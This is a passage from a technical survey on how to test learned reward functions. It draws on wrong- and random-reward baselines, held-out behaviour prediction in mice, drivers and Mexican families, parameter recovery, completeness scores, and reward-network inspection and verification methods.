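| True | 100 | −198 |
| Zero | 0 | −198 |
| Reversed | −100 | −198 |

The robot keeps hopping in all three cases. Under the reversed reward, an agent that learned by trial and error would instead discover that falling ends the run with no further penalty, and would fall immediately.

If the data also include slow hops, which earn 0.5 each, fast and slow hops score equally under the zero reward, and slow hops score higher under the reversed reward. Wrong rewards therefore work only if nearly every way of staying within the data is also good for the task. Li and colleagues call this a positive data bias. They prove that if an algorithm is pessimistic enough and the data have this bias with respect to a set of rewards, training on any reward in the set gives a nearly optimal policy, even if the true reward is not in the set.

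The experiments follow this pattern. In most of the Hopper and Walker2d data sets, longer recordings have higher returns because a fall ends the recording. The two algorithms with the strongest guarantees of pessimism generally did well there with wrong rewards, and in a few cases did better than with the true reward. The effect was weaker when the recordings came from many different policies. HalfCheetah recordings all have the same length, and in most cases training on wrong rewards there did no better than copying the recorded behaviour. Another popular algorithm, CQL, failed with wrong rewards on almost all the Walker2d data, so performance with a wrong reward depends on the algorithm as well as the data.

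Before training on wrong rewards, Li and colleagues deleted the transitions that mark the end of a run. This matters for Hopper and Walker2d, because an algorithm trained with those transitions could have learned that no penalty follows a fall, and the reversed reward might have made falling attractive.

Similar behaviour appeared in 15 tasks where a robot arm has to reach a goal, such as pushing an object into place. A successful recording ends with a signal that the agent can stay at the goal indefinitely, while a failed one stops after 500 steps and gives no information about what would happen next. Pessimism therefore favours the successful recordings. In several tasks, the most pessimistic algorithms, even when trained with wrong rewards, reached more new goals than a policy that copied the recordings.

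Li and colleagues recommend running wrong rewards alongside the true one, and they turn the results into an estimate of the data's bias:

estimated bias = best return / (best return − worst return from a wrong reward)

If the best return is 100 and the worst of the three wrong rewards still gives 80, the estimate is 5. If the worst gives 0, the estimate is 1. The formula uses the worst of the three because its purpose is to test whether any reward would be good enough. Someone testing a learned reward should use the best of the three as the floor, since a learned reward has to do better than every uninformative one.

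Learning by trial and error avoids pessimism about missing data, but a constant reward can still teach good behaviour if that behaviour changes how long a run lasts. For example, a reward of +1 per step teaches an agent to stay upright if falling ends the run, and −1 per step teaches it to finish quickly if only reaching the goal ends the run. Shin and colleagues cite earlier work in which policies trained on this kind of constant reward often matched those trained on the true reward.

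### Random rewards for mathematics

A similar result in language models caused more surprise. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a model receives a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. They call this correct reward an "upper bound" on the quality of supervision. They then replaced it with weaker or wrong rewards, including one assigned by coin toss and one given only for particular incorrect answers.

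The model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Before training, it scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. The table gives its gains in percentage points and two normalised scores calculated from them.

| Reward | Gain | Floor: starting model | Floor: random reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 | 100% | 100% |
| Model's own most common answer | 27.1 | 93% | 74% |
| One correctly labelled problem | 26.0 | 89% | 60% |
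| Incorrect answer | 24.1 | 83% | 35% |
| Random | 21.4 | 74% | 0% |
| Answer in the required box | 13.8 | 47% | −99% |

A random reward achieved 74% of the oracle's gain, which came from rewarding correct answers, and a reward for incorrect answers achieved 83%. A researcher who reported only that a new learned reward achieved three-quarters of the oracle's gain would therefore have no evidence that the reward contained any information.

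The effect of a random or incorrect reward varies between models and tests. Such rewards barely changed the OLMo models' scores, while correct rewards improved them. Llama models gained little or got worse. The 2025 edition of AIME is a harder competition, with problems newer than the training data of all the models in the study. On that test, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the others changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

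Shao and colleagues point to the model's existing habit of writing Python code in its answers, although it could not run the code. Before training, about 65% of its answers contained code, and these were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Every reward raised the share with code, typically to 90% or more. This shift can explain only part of the gain. If every answer had contained code and the two accuracies had stayed the same, the score would have risen by 11.5 points, to 60.9%, rather than by 21.4.

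### The dispute over the random-reward result

Some of the gain may come from a starting score that was too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including this one. They found that most reported lower accuracy for the starting model than official or standardised evaluations did. Better prompts, sampling settings and answer extraction could recover some of the gains without training. In quite a few cases, the trained model was worse than the starting model when properly evaluated.

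Correcting the floor would also change the ratios. In the experiment above, the final scores were 78.5% with correct rewards and 70.8% with random ones. If a better prompt alone had raised the starting model's score to a hypothetical 65%, the gains would have been 13.5 and 5.8 points, and random rewards would have achieved 43% of the gain from correct rewards instead of 74%.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, also found that much of the apparent gain was recovery from an unsuitable chat format. They attribute the rest to memorization. Given only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the remaining text word for word 54.6% of the time and answered 53.6% of the problems correctly. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen did not reproduce the remaining text of any problem in a newer set.

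A further test used newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's accuracy on these, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and reversed rewards quickly made it worse. One would expect this ordering if the reward matters, and it supports the memory explanation. However, long arithmetic expressions differ in kind from MATH-500 problems, so a habit that helps with one may not help with the other.

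The first version of *Spurious Rewards* did not settle what caused the gains. The later conference version attributes them to clipping, a rule in the training algorithm that limits how much one update can raise the probability of a word. With a limit of 20%, a word with a probability of 0.8 can rise by 0.16, while one with a probability of 0.01 can rise by only 0.002. Random rewards don't push the model in any particular direction on average, but clipping could still strengthen its existing tendencies.

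Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They derive limits on the size of the clipping effect and conclude that it provides no meaningful learning signal. In their analysis, clipping makes the model's answers less varied, which does not by itself make them more accurate. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, so they reject the view that such gains occur only in models that may have memorised the test. However, they cite experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards did not consistently help and sometimes did harm.

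*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks inside the model for signs of memorized answers and identifies layers that appear to switch it from reasoning to recall. However, the paper treats problems that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, which assumes part of what it sets out to explain.

The cause is therefore still unknown, but a learned reward can be tested without knowing it. The test requires a random-reward run on the same model, problems and settings as a baseline, because these baselines differ between studies even within one family of models.

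### Which rows recent papers include

Papers from 2025 and 2026 differ in which of these comparisons they report. The language-model studies compare a correct reward with several wrong ones because they are studying wrong rewards. Many papers that propose a new training signal have reported gains on Qwen models without a wrong-reward baseline. When Shao and colleagues tried two of those signals on other models, the gains mostly disappeared.

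Wu and colleagues have the fullest set of comparisons. They include correct, random, reversed and commonly chosen incorrect rewards, and they measure the starting model in four ways. They also report pass@16, the share of problems for which at least one of 16 attempts by the starting model is right. This is a different kind of oracle, because picking out the right attempt requires the answer key. They use it as a plausible upper limit on what the starting model can already do, so a trained model that exceeds it has probably done more than learn to choose better among answers it could already give.

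Two of the 2026 reward-learning papers described earlier each include one side of the comparison. Ji and colleagues also trained agents on the true reward, which provides an oracle. Wang and colleagues included constant and random rewards in their ranking test but did not use them to set a floor for trained policies.

Readers who have the raw scores for the oracle, the learned reward, each wrong reward and the untrained policy can calculate the normalised score with any floor they consider fair. They can't do this if a paper reports only percentages of an oracle. With the raw scores, they can also see when the oracle and the floor are too close for the normalised score to mean much. On the mixed-quality HalfCheetah data, the oracle and the floor are 203.5 points apart, so a change of 100 points in the learned reward's score, about 2% of the oracle's return, moves the normalised score by 49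 percentage points.

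## Predicting behaviour the reward was not fitted to

Nobody knows the true reward of a mouse, a driver choosing a road, a doctor choosing a treatment, or a family deciding whether to send a child to school, so researchers can't train an oracle on it. They can collect more behaviour, however. They fit a reward to some of the recordings, combine it with a model of how the agent plans, and test how well the two together predict the rest.

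Researchers usually score the predictions in one of two ways. The held-out log-likelihood is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each action the agent actually took. If those probabilities were 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, the score is (−0.22 − 0.69 − 2.30)/3, or −1.07. Guessing evenly among four actions scores −1.39, and perfect prediction scores 0. The match rate is the share of cases in which the agent chose exactly the action or route that the model rated most probable.

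The match rate does not measure how confident the model's predictions are. Multiplying a reward by ten leaves the best route unchanged, but it makes the predicted probabilities more extreme, so the likelihood falls sharply wherever the prediction is wrong.

### Mice in a labyrinth

Several research groups have used recordings of mice that spent seven hours in a dark labyrinth with 127 nodes. Ten thirsty mice could drink at one end node, at most once every 90 seconds. Ten others were not short of water and had no water port.

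A mouse's goals probably change as it drinks and gets tired. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, therefore modelled the reward at time t as a weighted sum of maps:

r_t(s) = α₁(t)u₁(s) + α₂(t)u₂(s) + …

Each map u gives every node a value, and the weights α change slowly. For the thirsty mice, the method produced one map for water and one for home, the labyrinth's entrance.

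Ashwood and colleagues tried many values for the number of maps, the discount factor and other settings, and kept the ones that best predicted held-out runs. This is a sensible way to choose settings, but a final score computed on the same runs will be slightly too high. An unbiased score requires a third set of runs that nobody uses until the settings are chosen.

Newer models let the mouse switch between intentions, each with its own reward. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) uses a network with a memory of earlier steps to estimate the current intention. On 238 stretches of 500 steps, its held-out score with three intentions was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for an earlier switching model. If these scores are natural logarithms per step, the typical probability given to the mouse's actual move rose from 48% to 52%.

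They also varied the number of intentions, both for the mice and for recordings of people steering a robot arm.

| Intentions | Score, mice | Score, robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.87 | −2.52 |
| 2 | −0.76 | −1.81 |
| 3 | −0.65 | −1.43 |
| 4 | −0.59 | −1.17 |
| 5 | −0.55 | −0.97 |
| 6 | −0.52 | −0.82 |

The scores keep improving as intentions are added, but with five or more, the robot recordings break into pieces too short to name, such as brief adjustments of the gripper. Choosing the model by its score alone would produce rewards that nobody could interpret.

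Part of the improvement may also be an artefact. The network's input at each step includes the action taken at that step, which the model is supposed to predict. Suppose a mouse turns left or right at random, and the model has one intention that favours each direction. Without knowing the turn, no model can average a log-likelihood better than −0.69 per turn. A network that receives the turn as input can select the matching intention and score close to 0, and more intentions would give it more ways to match. Feeding the network only earlier actions would remove this doubt.

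Brain recordings offer a check that doesn't depend on predicting movement. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) inferred rewards from mice exploring an arena and compared them with dopamine levels, which the method had not used. The correlation between average inferred reward and average dopamine level was about 0.3, so one accounts for about 9% of the variance in the other. This is some evidence that the reward relates to the mouse's motivation, although a similar correlation could arise if both varied with how much the mouse was moving.

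### Why a good copy passes too

A model without a reward can predict held-out runs as well as a model with one. Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) show this in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* for their own method, the earlier switching model in the comparison above. When each action leads to only one next state and their model ignores history, it takes the same form as a standard model of animal behaviour that has hidden modes but no rewards. Both models give a probability for each move in each state and mode.

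The equivalence holds more generally, because the formula from Cao and colleagues turns any copy of the behaviour into a reward with the same held-out score.

A learned reward can still predict better than a copy of the behaviour when data are scarce. In the labyrinth, a reward with one value per node has 127 parameters, while a table of probabilities for four actions has 381, so the reward is easier to estimate. A better score would show that the reward summarises the runs well, but the mouse might still be following habits.

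To distinguish a learned reward from a copy of the behaviour, an experimenter has to change something that makes their predictions differ. If a barrier blocks the mouse's usual corridor to the water, the copy predicts that the mouse will keep turning towards the barrier, while the reward predicts that it will take the next-best path once it knows about the barrier. This test resembles retraining in a changed environment, except that the predictions are checked against the real animal's behaviour.

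Moving the water port would be less useful for testing these rewards, because they attach value to a node rather than to water, so the experimenter would have to move the reward's peak by hand. Another option is to compare the two groups of mice. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) inferred "thirsty" and "tired" intentions for the mice short of water, and "exploring" and "tired" intentions for the others. A harder test would use one group's "tired" reward to predict when and how the other group heads home.

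### Drivers going somewhere new

Drivers change their destination from trip to trip, so a study of route choice automatically includes some of this variation. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) learned a reward for moving from each road segment to the next, using features such as travel time, distance, surface and road type. The learned reward does not include the destination. For a new trip, a planner finds the highest-reward path to wherever the driver is going.

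A copy of the behaviour would need to store the right turn for every combination of segment and destination. With 1,000 segments and three possible turns at each, that is 3 million entries, compared with 3,000 for the reward.

The researchers split trips from a two-week period by date, half for training and half for testing. The table shows the worldwide results for driving. Overlap is the number of segments that the predicted and actual routes share, divided by the number that appear in either.

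| Reward | Exact match | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time only | 38.9% | 0.654 |
| Travel time with hand-set penalties | 42.8% | 0.691 |
| Learned | 49.6% | 0.721 |

The learned reward matched about 16% more routes than the hand-set one, which is an increase of 6.8 percentage points.

In a smaller test on nine cities, likelihood and match rate favoured different rewards. A reward with a separate adjustment for every road segment matched 49.3% of driving routes, compared with 45.5% for a simple linear reward. But its average negative log-likelihood was worse, at 26.7 compared with 3.9 (lower is better), because it gave almost no probability to many of the routes it failed to match. The match rate matters more for a navigation app that shows one route, and the likelihood matters more for studying how firmly drivers hold their preferences.

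This is a stronger test than repeating the same trips, but not by as much as the number of destinations suggests. The test trips use the same road network within the same fortnight, and commuters repeat their journeys. The trips were also recorded from people using the app's navigation mode, so some of the agreement may come from drivers following routes that Google suggested.

A reward can predict well and still misdescribe what drivers want, as an example from Nottingham shows. The map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, so the map data gave the road a high penalty. Drivers used it anyway, and the model learned a large bonus for the gated segment that cancelled the error but did not reflect a preference for driving past gates. If somebody corrected the map and kept the bonus, the model would treat the road as more attractive than it really is.

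Barnes and colleagues also tested rewards learned in one region on trips in another, and accuracy fell. They conclude that drivers' preferences vary from place to place. Some of the fall could instead come from learned corrections for regional map errors, like the one in Nottingham.

### A subsidy that was not in the data

Economists have long inferred what people value from their choices, a practice they call structural estimation. In *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, Todd and Wolpin (2003) tested a structural model's predictions at a price that the families in their data had never faced.

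Mexico's PROGRESA programme, which began in 1997, paid poor rural families if their children attended school. The government randomly assigned 320 villages to receive payments and 186 to serve as controls. Todd and Wolpin fitted their model to data from the control families and to data from the treatment families collected before payments began. In the model, parents decide whether to have another child and whether each child attends school, works or stays at home. Their utility, the economist's equivalent of a reward, depends on things like household consumption and the children's schooling.

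The data did not show how families respond to a school subsidy, but children could work, and their wages varied. A family whose child could earn 100 pesos gives up that amount by sending the child to school, or only 40 pesos if it receives a subsidy of 60. The model could therefore predict families' responses to the subsidy from their responses to wages. This assumes that parents treat a peso of subsidy like a peso of their child's wages, which Todd and Wolpin could not check without using the data they had set aside.

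The researchers set aside the data from the villages that received payments because economists often revise a model until it fits, so a good fit to the data used in those revisions is weak evidence that the model is correct. The table compares the researchers' predictions with attendance in the villages that received payments.

| Children aged 12 to 15 | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Girls | 74.9% | 74.4% |
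| Boys | 77.1% | 76.3% |
| Girls behind in school | 72.3% | 71.4% |
| Boys behind in school | 72.9% | 71.6% |

The predictions were worse for children who were behind but had finished sixth grade. They overestimated attendance by 7.2 points for girls and 8.4 for boys.

Agreement to within a point or so is partly luck. Todd and Wolpin report on about 220 girls aged 12 to 15, which gives a margin of roughly ±6 points on the actual rate, so a five-point error could easily have gone unnoticed. For the boys, the model's prediction was 1.8 points too low at ages 12 and 13 and 4.4 points too high at 14 and 15, and these errors partly cancelled when the ages were combined.

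The size of the subsidy's effect is more informative than the attendance rate, because a model that copied what similar families had done before would predict no effect. For girls, the effect measured in the experiment was 7.9 to 10.3 points, and one of the model's predictions was 10.1, which copying could not have produced. For boys, the measured effect was smaller and usually not statistically significant, but the model predicted about the same effect as for girls. A model that predicted no effect would have done reasonably well for boys.

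The model also tended to underestimate attendance without the subsidy by a few points. Since it got attendance with the subsidy about right, it probably overestimated how strongly families respond to money. A forecast of the effect of doubling the payments, made with this model, would contain the same error.

Todd and Wolpin describe an earlier test that compared two models. In 1982, a firm offered older workers a bonus to retire. Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise used data from before the offer to fit a model in which workers look ahead and a standard statistical model without that assumption. The forward-looking model forecast more accurately how many workers would leave.

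### Choices that language models state

Language models can answer thousands of questions about their preferences, so collecting choices from them is easy. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tests whether a model's choices across many scenarios fit a single utility function, which gives each outcome a number and predicts that the model prefers the outcome with the higher number. The paper reports that more capable models make more coherent choices, and it interprets this as the emergence of value systems.

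A model's consistency should be compared with that of random choices. With three outcomes, six of the eight possible patterns of pairwise choices fit some ranking, so a model that chose at random would look consistent 75% of the time. With ten outcomes, the chance that random choices fit a ranking perfectly is about one in ten million. Consistency over a large set therefore rules out random answers.

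Even if a utility accurately predicts choices it was not fitted to, some other rule could have produced them. A program that always picks the outcome whose name comes first in the alphabet makes perfectly coherent choices, so a utility fitted to some of them would predict the rest very well, even though the choices depend only on the names. Renaming the outcomes would change the choices and reveal the rule. The paper raises the possibility that language models merely parrot opinions, and a model that parroted a consistent set of opinions would also pass this test.

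Sceptics can reasonably object that held-out questions in the same format still test the same kind of situation. Changing the order of the options or the wording would be a better test. A stronger one would fit the utility to a model's stated choices, then give the model a task in which acting on those choices means giving something up, and check whether the utility predicts what the model does.

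### Extracting the reward a second time

Researchers can also check whether their method would find the right reward if its assumptions held. This check, called parameter recovery, has four steps:

1. Take a reward, ideally the one fitted to the real agent.
2. Simulate an agent that follows it, and record as much behaviour as the real data contain.
3. Run the extraction method on the simulated recordings.
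4. Remove harmless differences such as scale, and compare the two rewards.

Ashwood and colleagues simulated an agent on a 5 by 5 grid, using a reward function with one map for home, one for water, and weights that changed over 50 time steps. They generated 200 runs, close to the number they had from real mice, and fitted the model to 80% of them. After they removed differences in scale and additive constants, the recovered maps and weights closely matched the originals. The model scored equally well on the held-out runs with two maps and with three, so they could not have used that score to determine how many goals the agent had.

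Recovery can be less accurate with other planted rewards. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) ran the same method on its own simulated agent with changing goals and found that it gave a "reasonable but noisier approximation" than the paper's new method.

If recovery fails, the details of the fitted reward are untrustworthy, even if the assumptions are true. A successful recovery is much less informative, because the simulated agent obeys the assumptions by construction. For example, the maze robot mistakenly goes to the stairwell more often than the socket, so any method that assumes Boltzmann rationality wrongly ranks the stairwell higher. An agent simulated from the resulting reward makes the same choices as the robot, so a second extraction perfectly recovers the same wrong reward.

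A more demanding version simulates an agent that plausibly breaks the method's assumptions, for instance by planning only a few steps ahead, and then infers its reward with the usual method. Sheng and colleagues did something similar with a simulated agent that gives up on its goal as it keeps meeting barriers. Its chance of giving up depends on a hidden count of barriers, which some of the methods they tested cannot represent.

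The two-intention model had the best held-out likelihood. It also had the lowest error on one measure of the recovered values for the "give up" intention, 5.60 compared with 6.74 for a method that fits a single reward. But for the original goal, the single-reward method had the smaller error, 2.06 compared with 2.40. So the model that best predicted behaviour was not the best at recovering both rewards, and only an experiment with known rewards could reveal this.

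### How predictable the behaviour is

Drivers with the same start and destination don't all take the same route, so a match rate of 49.6% may not be as poor as it sounds. Without the true reward, there is no perfect model to compare against, but the match rate can be compared with the predictability ceiling, which is the best accuracy any model could reach given how random the behaviour is.

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, built a score on this idea:

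completeness = (baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − irreducible error)

The baseline is a naive prediction, and the irreducible error is the error that remains when a model makes the best possible use of the available information. The formula has the same form as the normalised score used with oracles, but the ceiling replaces the oracle.

Suppose a driver takes the motorway on 90% of dry mornings and 60% of wet ones, and half of all mornings are wet. We score each prediction by its squared error, counting a motorway trip as 1 and anything else as 0. If the true probability is p and the model predicts q, the average squared error is p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

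- The baseline always predicts 50%, for an error of 0.25.
- A learned reward predicts 80% on dry mornings and 60% on wet ones, for an average error of 0.17.
- The true probabilities have an average error of 0.165, which nothing can beat.

Completeness is 0.08/0.085, or 94%. The route with the highest reward matches the route taken on only 75% of mornings, but no model that predicts from the weather alone could do better.

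In real data, the true probabilities are unknown, so researchers estimate the ceiling with a very flexible predictor. The simplest is a lookup table, which records how often each choice followed each situation and predicts those frequencies for new cases. It needs no theory of the driver, but it needs many observations of every situation. With n training mornings of each type, its expected error is 0.165 × (1 + 1/n). With 1,000 mornings of each type, the estimated completeness is still 94%. With ten, the table's error is 0.1815, and the estimate rises to 117%. A result above 100% shows that the flexible predictor has not reached the ceiling, but the predictor could also have fallen short when the result is 98%.

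A large neural network can replace the table when there are too many situations to list. It has the same bias, because an imperfect predictor makes the ceiling look lower, and the reward more complete, than they really are. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) notes that estimating both the model's error and the irreducible error requires cross-validation, which means repeatedly fitting to most of the data and testing on the rest.

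The ceiling also depends on the predictor's inputs. If nobody recorded the weather, the best possible prediction is 75% every morning, and a model that predicts 75% is 100% complete. For the mice, a predictor given a mouse's locations over the last few minutes will have a higher ceiling than one given only its current node.

Even a rough estimate of the ceiling on accuracy can change how good a result looks. The learned reward in Google Maps would have achieved 66% of the possible improvement over travel time alone if the most common route for each trip accounted for 55% of drivers, but 30% if that route accounted for 75%.

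Some theories of human choice predict behaviour almost as accurately as any model could from the same inputs. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) lists several settings where economic models are nearly complete in this sense, including the value people place on simple lotteries and average cooperation in repeated games.

A model may be nearly complete only because it is flexible. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore reports completeness alongside restrictiveness, which *Theory as data compression* (2026) describes as a test of how well a model can fit synthetic data. A restrictive model fits most synthetic data badly, so a good fit to real data is stronger evidence for it. A reward with a free value for each state-action pair isn't restrictive at all under Boltzmann rationality, because it can reproduce any set of action probabilities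 above zero. It could reach 100% completeness even for an agent with no goals. A reward with one value per state rules out many patterns of behaviour, so a high completeness score is better evidence for it.

Even when a model is restrictive and fully complete, we can't tell which of several equivalent rewards is correct. For a Boltzmann-rational robot in the five-square maze, the shaped reward has the same completeness as the ground truth on any amount of data. So does the action-bound reward, until somebody crosses the side corridors and its predictions fail. A lookup table built in the old maze then fails too, so estimating the new ceiling requires recordings of the robot in the new maze.

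## Inspecting the reward and asking people about it

All the tests so far judge a reward by its values or by the behaviour that goes with it. A person can also examine what those values depend on. Suppose a car learns a reward from recordings of a human driver. The reward may favour braking when the road ahead is blocked, or braking when the brake light on the dashboard is on. Either reward would fit the recordings, because the light comes on every time the driver brakes.

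Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) use a similar example in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* to argue for inspecting rewards directly. They expect this to be easier than inspecting a policy because goals are often simpler than the means of reaching them. A passenger in a strange city can't predict each turn a friend will take to the airport, but can predict that they will get there.

### Saliency maps and altered inputs

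A reward network is a neural network that takes in a description of a step, often an image, and outputs a reward. Michaud and colleagues inspected such networks in three ways:

- A gradient saliency map shows how quickly the reward would change with a small change in each pixel.
- An occlusion map shows how much the reward changes when the researcher blurs each region of the image.
- An altered input is an image that the researcher makes by hand to test a specific guess, such as a maze with its goal removed.

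The maps suggest what the reward depends on, and altering the inputs tests this. A gradient alone can mislead. For example, if a reward jumps from 0 to 1 when a pixel's brightness passes 0.5, the gradient at 0.9 is zero, even though switching the pixel off would reduce the reward to 0.

The researchers trained their networks by regression on the true reward, which should be easier than learning from people. In one task, an agent on an 11 by 11 grid earns 1 for covering a goal in the top left or bottom right corner. The network received images of the grid before and after each move. Computing the correct reward requires both images, because the agent hides the goal when it covers it. But the saliency map showed that the learned reward depended almost entirely on the image after the move.

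Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network had learned to output 0 if a goal was visible and 1 otherwise. Tests with altered images supported this guess.

| Altered image | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | About 1 |
| Two goals, with the agent covering one | 1 | About 0 |
| Many goals | 1 | Negative |

This rule is wrong, but it did no harm in a new grid with a goal in each corner. Covering one of the two goals raised the learned reward from slightly below zero to about zero, so the agent still gained by going to a goal. Policies trained on the learned and true rewards had almost identical returns. The rule would fail in a grid with an object that removes every goal, because an agent trained on it would go to that object.

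The researchers also learned rewards for two Atari games. In Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks, the learned reward depended mainly on the ball. In Seaquest, a submarine game, it depended mainly on the score display. Seaquest updates its display the moment the player scores, so a network can predict the reward by checking whether the digits have changed. Breakout updates its display one step too late for this. Hiding the display left the Breakout reward unchanged but made the Seaquest reward much noisier.

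### What a map can't predict

A reward that depends on the wrong thing doesn't always produce a worse policy. Michaud and colleagues trained policies on the true and learned rewards, with and without the score display.

| Game | True reward | Learned reward | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout, score hidden | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
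| Seaquest, score hidden | 934 | 540 | 58% |

The Breakout reward had the more reassuring map, but policies trained on it did no better relative to the oracle than those trained on the Seaquest reward. These comparisons are rough, because the table gives no margins of error. Hiding the display nearly halved the Seaquest return even for the policy trained on the true reward, which doesn't depend on the display.

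Michaud and colleagues say saliency maps are only weakly linked to policies because they give equal weight to all changes in reward. Multiplying a reward by 100 changes its outputs but not the optimal policy, while swapping the values of the best and second-best states may change the outputs only slightly and the policy a lot. They suggest that future methods build in a measure of difference such as EPIC, which ignores harmless changes. They also warn that inspection can create a false sense of security because it may miss problems.

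The same approach works on text. The keyword test in *The Alignment Auditor* altered prompts and measured the effect on plausible rewards.

### A short exam for a robot

A tester can ask questions about a reward instead of looking inside it. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) looked for the shortest set of questions that would show whether a robot's reward agrees with a person's. They call a robot exactly aligned in an environment if its policy is optimal under the person's reward.

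They assume that both rewards are weighted sums of the same features. For each choice in the environment, the tester separately adds up the features that would follow from the better option and from the worse one. The robot passes if its weights give the better option a higher total for every choice.

Suppose a delivery robot crosses squares of pavement and mud. Its owner's reward is −1 for each pavement square and −4 for each mud square, and the robot's weights are p for pavement and m for mud. If we ignore discounting and the robot faces only three choices, the conditions are as follows.

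| Better option | Worse option | Owner's totals | Condition for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pavement | 2 mud | −6 and −8 | 6p > 2m |
| 2 mud | 10 pavement | −8 and −10 | 2m > 10p |
| 3 pavement | 2 mud | −3 and −8 | 3p > 2m |

The first two conditions together require m to lie between 5p and 3p, which is possible only if p is negative. The robot must therefore treat mud as three to five times as bad as pavement. Any robot that does so also meets the third condition, so the tester needs to ask only the first two questions.

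A robot with weights of −10 and −35 passes, although its weights are far from the owner's. A robot with weights of −1 and −2 fails, and so does one with a reward of zero, which has no preference between the routes.

Passing guarantees only that the robot will make these particular choices correctly. A robot with weights of −1 and −4.8 would pass, but given a new choice between 9 pavement squares and 2 mud squares, it would take the pavement when its owner would prefer the mud. Brown and colleagues prove that two tests are enough to cover every environment with the same states and reward, but the tester must be able to build any environment and see the robot's entire optimal policy in it.

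The certificate also assumes that the robot plans perfectly for its reward and answers questions according to the same reward. If the tester can only watch the robot's actions, exact certification is impossible, because the robot might act differently the next time it reaches the same state.

People can rarely write down their reward function, so Brown and colleagues built tests for a simulated driving task from preferences between trajectories. With simulated people, the best tests classified every candidate reward correctly, and one of them needed only six of the 100 questions used to build it. In a pilot, a test built from real people's preferences was 72% accurate. Whether that is good depends on how many of the candidates were aligned. If 70% were misaligned, a test that rejected every candidate would be 70% accurate.

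### Explaining the reward in familiar situations

A robot may give the right answers in every training situation, but for reasons that fail elsewhere. Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (*Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, 2023) try to find such errors by having the robot explain its reward.

In their example, a self-driving car learns from recordings in which drivers stop for people walking dogs. The recordings contain no dogs on their own. The car may have learned to stop for people, for people with dogs, for people or dogs, or for any object. All four rewards give the right value when a person crosses with two dogs. But if an explanation of that value gives dogs almost no weight, the car probably won't stop for a stray dog.

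The method begins with a probability distribution over rewards, learned from ranked trajectories. It then repeats these steps:

1. The tester picks situations from the training data.
2. For each one, the system reports the most probable reward and how much each feature contributed.
3. The tester approves the explanation or rejects it. After a rejection, the tester sees an explanation from another plausible reward and says which is closer to the right reasoning.
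4. The system updates the distribution to fit the tester's answers.

If the reward is a weighted sum, its gradient is the list of weights, so one fully correct explanation determines the reward. Choosing between two explanations gives less information. Mahmud and colleagues calculate that if the explanations are random, each answer halves the set of possible rewards on average, so seven answers would remove about 99% of the set. They note that real explanations may not be random.

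The researchers tested the method on five small tasks and averaged the results over 60 random seeds. The training data in each task left out something important, such as lava, or contained features that always appeared together. The table shows the average true reward that policies earned in new versions of each task. The explanations were either gradients or saliency maps, which keep only the size of each gradient.

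| Task | No explanations | Ranked gradients | Ranked saliency maps | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding water | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Stopping for people and dogs | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
| Avoiding lava | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |
| Choosing a safe road | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
| Collecting coins | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

Gradients brought the policies close to optimal in four of the five tasks. Adding more ranked trajectories from the same source did not have this effect, because accuracy stopped improving after 128 trajectories for the simple rewards and 1,024 for the neural networks.

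People did worse on the dog task with saliency maps than with no explanations. The maps showed that dogs mattered but not whether the car should stop for them, because a feature with a weight of 5 produces the same map as one with a weight of −5. With five features, even a perfect saliency map leaves up to 32 possible combinations of signs.

The paper doesn't describe any human testers, and it uses features that people can name, such as lava or potholes. People would find it much harder to judge whether an explanation is right if the features were thousands of pixels.

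### Scoring a reward against a person's ranking

A person who can't judge an explanation may still be able to rank behaviour, and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient can then score a reward against that ranking. Its full formula, which allows for ties, is

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of agreements and Q is the number of disagreements. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person.

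Muslimani and colleagues compute the coefficient for their car example, in which a safe drive returns 10, staying parked 0, a crash −50, and a risky drive 4 on average. The reward's ranking differs from a cautious person's on only one of the six pairs, because it places the risky drive above staying parked. The coefficient is therefore (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A crash penalty of more than 90 would move the risky drive below staying parked and raise the coefficient to 1.

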